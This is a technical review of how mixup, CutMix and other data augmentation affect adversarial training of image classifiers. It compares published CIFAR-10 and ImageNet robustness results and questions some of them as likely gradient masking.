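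On 100 classes of ImageNet, Laugros and colleagues report better robustness to nineteen corruptions and five attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy. Four of the attacks ran for only ten steps and AutoAttack was not included, so the attack results are weak evidence of robustness for a network trained on one-step attacks. Laugros and colleagues also found that mixing before the attack made their networks more robust than mixing after it. Their method draws different images for each blend, so attacking first would double the number of attacks. Blending a batch with a shuffled copy of itself avoids the extra attacks.

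Lau and colleagues' interpolated joint space adversarial training also mixes images before attacking them. Its attack perturbs an image code from a normalizing flow, a generative network that converts an image into a code and back without losing information.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.16% clean accuracy and 47.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.15% and 44.71% for plain adversarial training. Mixup contributed little to this result, because the same attack on unmixed images worked almost as well. Exact reconstruction mattered much more. When Lau and colleagues replaced the flow with a generator that reproduces images only approximately, clean accuracy fell to 76.43% and AutoAttack accuracy to 43.10%. TRADES, which needs no generator, reached 82.86% and 48.87% in the same tests.

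Words cannot be averaged like pixels, so *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si et al., 2020) applies manifold mixup to a pretrained language model. It blends the hidden states (the model's internal representations) of two texts, blends their labels in the same proportion, and fine-tunes the model on these blends together with adversarial texts. The attacks replace words instead of shifting pixels within a limit, so robust accuracies for text and images are not comparable.

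### Masking and mixing

Masking and mixing adversarial training, the method for which Adachi and colleagues retrained AVmixup, varies the strength of the perturbation across a single image. It computes a ten-step PGD perturbation δ and draws a random rectangle, as CutMix does. One copy of the image gets the perturbation only inside the rectangle and another gets it only outside. The method then blends the copies with a random weight w. Both show the same picture, so blending changes only the perturbation:

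$$\tilde x=x+\delta\odot\big(wM+(1-w)(1-M)\big)$$

The mask M is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. At w = 0.75, a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 6/255 inside the rectangle and 2/255 outside.

The labels are odd because they become more confident as the perturbation gets stronger. According to the published formula, the true class's share in each copy equals the fraction of the image that the perturbation covers, and the other classes divide the rest. An unperturbed image would therefore give its true class no probability. If the rectangle covers a quarter of the image, the copies give the true class 0.25 and 0.75, and the blend at w = 0.75 gives it 0.375, which is also the average strength of the perturbation as a share of the original δ. The formula may be a misprint, but if the experiments used it, it would reverse the slope that an attack follows, as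 in the combination of AVmixup and Feature Scatter.

The results look like gradient masking. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255:

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.83% | 58.66% | 50.80% | 30.16% |
| Masking and mixing, one-hot labels | WideResNet-34-10 | 90.21% | 60.14% | 49.25% | – |
| Masking and mixing, soft labels | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.16% | 83.35% | 80.66% | 56.90% |
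| Masking and mixing, soft labels | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.09% | 73.67% | 63.06% | 55.04% |

Switching from PGD-20 to CW-20 lowers the larger network's robust accuracy by 24 points. Soft labels add 31 points under PGD-20. A slightly shallower network scores 18 points lower under PGD-20 but only 2 points lower under CW-20, although a real loss of robustness should show up under both. Adachi and colleagues also report that their network still performed well at 32/255, four times the training limit, which they interpret as good generalisation. A change of 32/255 is an eighth of the colour range, so a failing attack is the more likely explanation.

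They did not run AutoAttack, a targeted margin attack or a black-box search, and their PGD and CW attacks took at most 20 steps. The 56.90% is therefore an upper bound, and a loose one if the labels make attacks less effective. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under CW-20 was 18.48%, below the 22.98% that Lee and colleagues reported for plain adversarial training.

The result with one-hot labels is more believable. That version gained 4.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.6 points under PGD-20. The one-hot version of AVmixup in the same ablation had similar clean accuracy but was about 4.5 points less robust under PGD-20. Varying the perturbation across the image may therefore help by itself, though a PGD-20 result is not enough to confirm it.

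### Interpolating around a single image

Two recent methods from overlapping groups of researchers also avoid blending different images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* introduces RPAT, which takes a point x̃ = x + α(x′ − x) between an image x and its adversarial version x′. It adds a penalty to the ordinary adversarial loss:

$$\left\|\frac{z(\tilde x)-z(x)}{\alpha}-\frac{z(x')-z(\tilde x)}{1-\alpha}\right\|^2$$

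The penalty is zero when the logits, z, change at the same rate before and after x̃. For example, if the attack reduces the true class's lead from 3 to 1, the lead halfway along should be 2. AVmixup assigns a soft label to every point on the line, whereas RPAT keeps the one-hot label for the adversarial image and adds a penalty only for uneven change. An even change should also make gradients more useful to an attacker, so this penalty seems less likely than soft labels to produce false robustness.

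The idea came from comparing the logits of clean and attacked images in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The two sets of logits differed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. The proposed explanation is that training puts too much emphasis on making the network insensitive to perturbations of difficult images, and leaves the class boundary too close to them. A simpler possibility is that the correct class has only a small lead on difficult images to begin with, so a small change in the logits is enough to cause an error.

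The other method, *Robust Alignment*, blends the attacked versions of two randomly altered copies of the same image. Both methods have the same published baselines, so their results are directly comparable. One baseline is consistency training, which makes the network's predictions agree on the adversarial versions of two altered copies, without interpolation. All figures are averages over three runs with a ResNet-18 at 8/255:

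| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| Adversarial with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% | 58.22% | 24.88% |
| Consistency | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| Consistency with RPAT | 84.12% | 48.98% | 60.33% | 26.31% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

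Consistency training with RPAT is the best of these on every measure. Compared with plain adversarial training, it raises clean accuracy by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100, and it also improves AutoAttack accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adding RPAT to plain adversarial training raised accuracy more under AutoAttack (1.3 points) than under PGD-20 (0.7), the reverse of the pattern with guided interpolation. But adding RPAT to other methods sometimes lowered accuracy. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.15 points, and with MART, a variant that gives misclassified images more weight, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

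Robust Alignment beats plain adversarial training on both clean and AutoAttack accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it leads consistency training by only 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively, which is about the size of the variation between runs. With a WideResNet-28-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76% and left clean accuracy at about 87.5%. It did better when Wang and colleagues added it to ReBAT, which already averages the network's weights during training. On a PreActResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%, while RPAT added less than 0.2 points to either.

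Interpolating the network's weights can give a similar gain in robustness without changing any image or label. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) blends the weights from the previous and current epochs, which steadies the class boundaries during training. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 26.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above Robust Alignment's 25.65%. Wang and colleagues quote its clean accuracy as 56.04%, about 2.5 points below Robust Alignment's.

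## Mixup and CutMix in large robust-training recipes

Recipes for training large robust networks often include ordinary mixup or CutMix, mainly to prevent robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, mixup did no better than stopping training early. But when researchers also averaged the network's weights over training, CutMix raised robust accuracy by about three points under an attack as strong as AutoAttack, and large networks also gained clean accuracy. Results on ImageNet conflict, with one group gaining nine points of robust accuracy by removing heavy augmentation and another gaining five by adding it.

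### Mixing compared with early stopping

Data augmentation changes the training images each time the network sees them, which makes individual images harder to memorise. On CIFAR-10 the usual changes are random crops and horizontal flips. Mixup and CutMix change the images much more, so they seemed promising for reducing robust overfitting.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% soon after the learning rate first dropped, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. When they continued training a published ImageNet network, its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5%.

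They then tried several remedies on a PreActResNet-18, including mixup and cutout, which blanks out a random square of the image. For each remedy they tested a range of settings and kept the best, a 14-pixel square for cutout and α = 1.4 for mixup. The last two columns average the final five epochs:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean, best epoch | PGD-10, best epoch | Clean, end | PGD-10, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
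| Adversarial, stopped early | 81.8% | 53.3% | – | – |
| With cutout | 83.6% | 53.3% | 83.2% | 51.2% |
| With mixup | 81.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% | 50.9% |

Mixup reduced robust overfitting, but the final network was still less robust than one whose training was stopped early. At its best epoch, the mixup network was 0.4 points ahead, which is too little to count as an improvement under a ten-step cross-entropy attack, especially since soft labels can weaken such attacks. Mixup also lowered clean accuracy. Rice and colleagues concluded that cutout and mixup were either too weak to stop the overfitting or so strong that the network learned too little. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier was the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping, and it raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

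### Adding weight averaging

A year later, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found that augmentation did help when combined with weight averaging, which Chen and colleagues had already used alongside distilled labels. They reported this in a preprint, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* is the later version of the preprint's work on augmentation.

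As in Generalist, the running average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each training step and takes the rest from the current weights. About 63% of the average therefore comes from the last 1,000 steps, roughly ten epochs in these experiments.

The main experiments used TRADES to train a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. CutMix was applied before the attack because pasting patches afterwards would destroy part of the perturbation. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was measured with AutoAttack's main gradient attacks combined with another multi-target attack. On CIFAR-10, the results of this combination were within about 0.1 points of AutoAttack's.

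| Augmentation | Robust accuracy, ordinary weights | Robust accuracy, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix was about a point less robust than random crops without weight averaging, much as the results of Rice and colleagues would suggest, but three points more robust with it. With averaging, clean accuracy also rose from 84.32% to 86.09%. The gain in robustness is well beyond chance, since the standard deviation over ten training runs was 0.39 points with random crops and 0.24 with CutMix.

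### Why averaging makes the difference

Rebuffi and colleagues' explanation is that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks that classify each image together. An ensemble works best when its members are about equally good but make different mistakes. For example, if three networks each misclassify 10% of images, but no two misclassify the same image, a majority vote would classify every image correctly.

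CutMix meets both conditions. Robust accuracy stays almost flat after the learning rate drops, so versions of the network saved at different epochs are about equally robust. They also make different mistakes. When three such versions from one training run were tested on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made.

The decay rate, 0.999 in the main experiments, controls the length of the weight average. Raising it always helped with CutMix, but with random crops robustness was highest at 0.9925, which averages over little more than an epoch. A longer average with random crops includes more overfitted weights.

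Real ensembles behaved similarly. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points, to 56.35%, while two networks trained with random crops gained less. The argument is weakest in moving from averaging predictions to averaging weights, because the two are equivalent only if the predictions change linearly with the weights. Rebuffi and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, but linearity in the pixels does not guarantee linearity in the weights, so the explanation may be wrong, though the measured gain doesn't depend on it.

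### Why CutMix did better than mixup

With averaged weights, mixup improved robust accuracy by only about one point over random crops, compared with three for CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this partly to the strength of mixing. The network still overfits when α is small because most blends are close to an original image, while a large α produces blends so unusual that they are hard to fit. Mixup did best at α = 0.2, the weakest useful mixing, whereas CutMix did best with patches 20 pixels wide, which replace 39% of a CIFAR-10 image.

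They suggest that robust networks depend on fine local detail, such as edges and textures. Mixup overlays two images and blurs this detail everywhere, while CutMix preserves it except at the border of the patch. To test this, they trained networks with one simple image change at a time. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points compared with the typical change, and coarsening the colour scale lowered it by up to 4. RandAugment applies random sequences of such changes, and removing these two and one other from it raised robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.51%. These results fit the explanation but are indirect evidence, because none of the changes blends two images.

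Diversity is another possible reason. Rebuffi and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each method and used a separate network to find each one's closest match among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. The closest match was a training image for 96% of mixup images and 84% of CutMix images, so CutMix images differed more from the training set. But diversity can't be the whole explanation, because cutout produced more robust models than mixup even though its images were almost as close to the training set, at 94%.

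### Network size

CutMix did not raise clean accuracy in every network. These CIFAR-10 results all use averaged weights and the same combined attack:

| Network | Clean, random crops | Clean, CutMix | Robust, random crops | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
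| WideResNet-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

The ResNet-18 lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy, an ordinary trade-off. The WideResNets gained on both measures, so a smaller training limit could not have produced the same result. The difference is probably due to the small networks' limited capacity, since CutMix makes the task harder.

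The gain in clean accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100. With the WideResNet-70-16, clean accuracy rose from 59.65% to 65.76% and robust accuracy from 30.62% to 33.24%. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by only 0.5. Many SVHN images contain several digits, so a pasted patch can easily cover the digit that matters.

CutMix labels are soft, but there is little sign that they weakened the attacks. For the WideResNet-70-16 trained with CutMix, adding targeted attacks to APGD-CE lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.65% to 60.07%. For a similar network trained without CutMix, it fell by a similar amount, from 59.39% to 57.21%. Square Attack found no further errors on either network. By contrast, the methods that perturb labels lost 25 points or more when the attacker switched from APGD-CE to targeted attacks.

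### Augmentation without mixing

In *Data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training* (2023), Lin Li and Michael Spratling argue that the right augmentation helps even without weight averaging. They distinguish an augmentation's diversity from its hardness, which is how difficult the changed images are to learn. *AROID* (2023), which builds on their work, explains that harder images reduce robust overfitting, but images that are too hard for the network lower both clean and robust accuracy even when the overfitting has gone. The best hardness therefore depends on the network and the training settings.

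This fits the earlier results, in which strong mixup was too hard for the PreActResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues trained, and CutMix lowered clean accuracy in small networks but not in large ones. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) addresses the same difficulty by combining simple and complex augmentations.

Li and Spratling's own scheme, IDBH, uses a more varied form of cropping, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing, which covers part of the image. It never combines two images. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) tests it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With ordinary adversarial training and no weight averaging, the network's best epoch had 84.64% clean accuracy and 50.66% robust accuracy, apparently measured with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was still 50.00% at the last epoch, so IDBH almost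 eliminated robust overfitting by itself.

A version with weight averaging, a different loss and a different learning-rate schedule reached 85.33% clean accuracy and 52.30% robust accuracy. It is as robust as the ResNet-18 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with CutMix, and its clean accuracy is 4.8 points higher. The CutMix network was trained with TRADES, which often lowers clean accuracy, so that may explain part of the gap. Still, this comparison is not evidence that a small network needs mixing.

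### Light augmentation on ImageNet

Vision Transformers normally need heavy augmentation to reach high clean accuracy. The standard recipe combines mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that this recipe works badly in adversarial training.

They first tried all sixteen combinations of the four augmentations on 100 ImageNet classes, using a very small transformer with three million weights. Random crops, flips and small colour changes stayed on throughout. These are some of the results at 4/255 under APGD-CE:

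| Added augmentation | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.78% | 39.22% |
| Random erasing | 67.28% | 39.22% |
| Mixup | 61.04% | 38.56% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 62.04% | 38.18% |
| All four | 56.64% | 35.38% |

Mixup alone lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.7. CutMix alone was not among the seven best combinations, so its robust accuracy was at most 37.62%, the lowest of those seven. It therefore did worse than mixup, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. This small network may have had too little capacity for either.

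Debenedetti and colleagues then changed the recipe step by step on the full ImageNet dataset, using XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million weights. The standard recipe gave 71.68% clean accuracy and 28.70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Introducing the perturbation limit gradually over the first ten epochs raised robust accuracy to 29.36%. Removing the four heavy augmentations gave the largest gain, raising it to 38.78%, and stronger weight decay then raised it to 41.78%. Clean accuracy ended at 72.34%, slightly higher than with the standard recipe.

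A nine-point change is larger than one would expect from underfitting alone, particularly as clean accuracy barely changed. Large-scale training can use only a few attack steps per image, and they also found that such short attacks were more effective throughout training against the network trained with the light recipe. Heavy augmentation may therefore have left the network training on weak adversarial examples, which may help explain the change.

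The light recipe also helped other architectures. A DeiT-S transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 32.70% to 37.90%, while that of a PoolFormer, a related design, rose only from 34.08% to 34.72%. ConvNeXt-T, a modernised convolutional network, failed to train with heavy augmentation but reached 44.44% without it.

### Heavy augmentation on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, recommend heavy augmentation, but only when adversarial training starts from a network already trained to classify clean ImageNet images. Their recipe combines mixup, CutMix, RandAugment, random erasing, weight averaging and label smoothing of 0.1.

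The table compares this recipe with random crops alone. Both use clean pre-training followed by 50 epochs of adversarial training at 4/255. Some networks have a convolutional stem, which replaces the usual division of the image into patches with a few convolutional layers at the input. The isotropic ConvNeXt keeps the same resolution throughout, like a Vision Transformer.

| Network | Clean, crops | Clean, heavy | AutoAttack, crops | AutoAttack, heavy |
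|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.4% | 71.0% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 69.1% | 69.1% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 68.0% | 64.5% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 69.5% | 69.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| Vision Transformer S | 66.8% | 65.2% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| Vision Transformer S with stem | 71.2% | 69.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

Heavy augmentation raised the ordinary ConvNeXts' robust accuracy by about five points without lowering clean accuracy. It did not improve the robustness of the two Vision Transformers, and it lowered their clean accuracy by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Singh and colleagues argue that such networks need longer training to benefit. Extending training to 300 epochs raised robust accuracy to 44.0% and 48.1%. Without a 300-epoch run using crops alone, it is unclear how much of that gain depended on heavy augmentation.

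### Why the ImageNet recipes disagree

The two groups' results are closer than their recommendations. For small transformers, Debenedetti and colleagues found that heavy augmentation did harm, and Singh and colleagues found no robust gain from it in 50 epochs. The real conflict concerns ConvNeXt-T, and the recipes differ in several other ways:

| Setting for ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
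|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Trained on clean images |
| Attack steps in training | 1 | 2 |
| Epochs of adversarial training | 110 | 50 or 300 |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Augmentation | Crops, flips, colour changes | Mixup, CutMix and others |
| Clean accuracy | 71.64% | 71.0% (50 epochs) |
| AutoAttack | 44.44% | 46.5% (50 epochs) |

The starting weights are the most convincing explanation. Singh and colleagues also tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, and training failed, as Debenedetti and colleagues had found. A network that already recognises clean images has an easier task early in training, when heavily augmented and attacked images are hardest to learn from. A large network and long training may also be enough. The 86-million-weight Vision Transformer in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* trained with heavy augmentation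 for 300 epochs and reached 53.50% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The gain from heavy augmentation also depends on the baseline. Debenedetti and colleagues' light recipe gave ConvNeXt-T 44.44% robust accuracy, 2.8 points more than Singh and colleagues got with crops alone, even though Singh and colleagues used clean pre-training. Heavy augmentation leads the crops-only baseline by 4.9 points but the light recipe by only 2.1. The extra attack step may account for about one of those 2.1 points, since Singh and colleagues measured a difference of 1.1 between one and two steps on the version with a stem. Pre-training could easily account for the rest.

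Singh and colleagues added all the parts of the heavy recipe together, so none of these experiments isolates the effect of mixup or CutMix. They report that weight averaging had little or no effect on robustness and that changing the amount of label smoothing had none. Weight averaging mattered much more on CIFAR-10, where training ran for 400 epochs on a far smaller dataset and robust overfitting had more time to develop.

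### Mixing in the leading models

Singh and colleagues trained their largest ConvNeXt for 250 epochs with the heavy recipe, which included both mixing and label smoothing. It reached 75.18% clean accuracy and 56.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, making it the most robust ImageNet network in their 2023 comparison. How much mixing contributed to this result is unknown.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-70-16 fifth and a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 ninth. These rankings give little information about mixing. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench records each model's clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, architecture, publication and use of extra data, none of which covers augmentation or label smoothing.

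The experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues at least show what CutMix adds to a recipe with many more training images. They used two of the same architectures and added either a million images from a generative model or 500,000 real ones from outside CIFAR-10. All the networks below use averaged weights, and the attack is the same combined one at 8/255:

| Network and added images | Clean, no CutMix | Clean, CutMix | Robust, no CutMix | Robust, CutMix |
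|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, generated | 85.97% | 87.33% | 60.73% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10, real | 89.42% | 89.90% | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| WideResNet-70-16, generated | 86.94% | 88.54% | 63.58% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16, real | 90.51% | 92.23% | 65.88% | 66.56% |

CutMix raises robust accuracy by about three points without extra images but by at most 0.7 points with them, and it lowers robust accuracy by a point on the smaller network with real extra images. This makes sense if CutMix improves robustness mainly by preventing overfitting, since a much larger training set already does that. With extra images, CutMix still improves clean accuracy, by 1.4 to 1.7 points in three of the four cases. On CIFAR-100 with generated images, CutMix raised clean accuracy by about 3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by about 1.2.

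Label smoothing has weaker support because Singh and colleagues, on ImageNet, and Pang and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, both found that it had at most a small effect on robustness.
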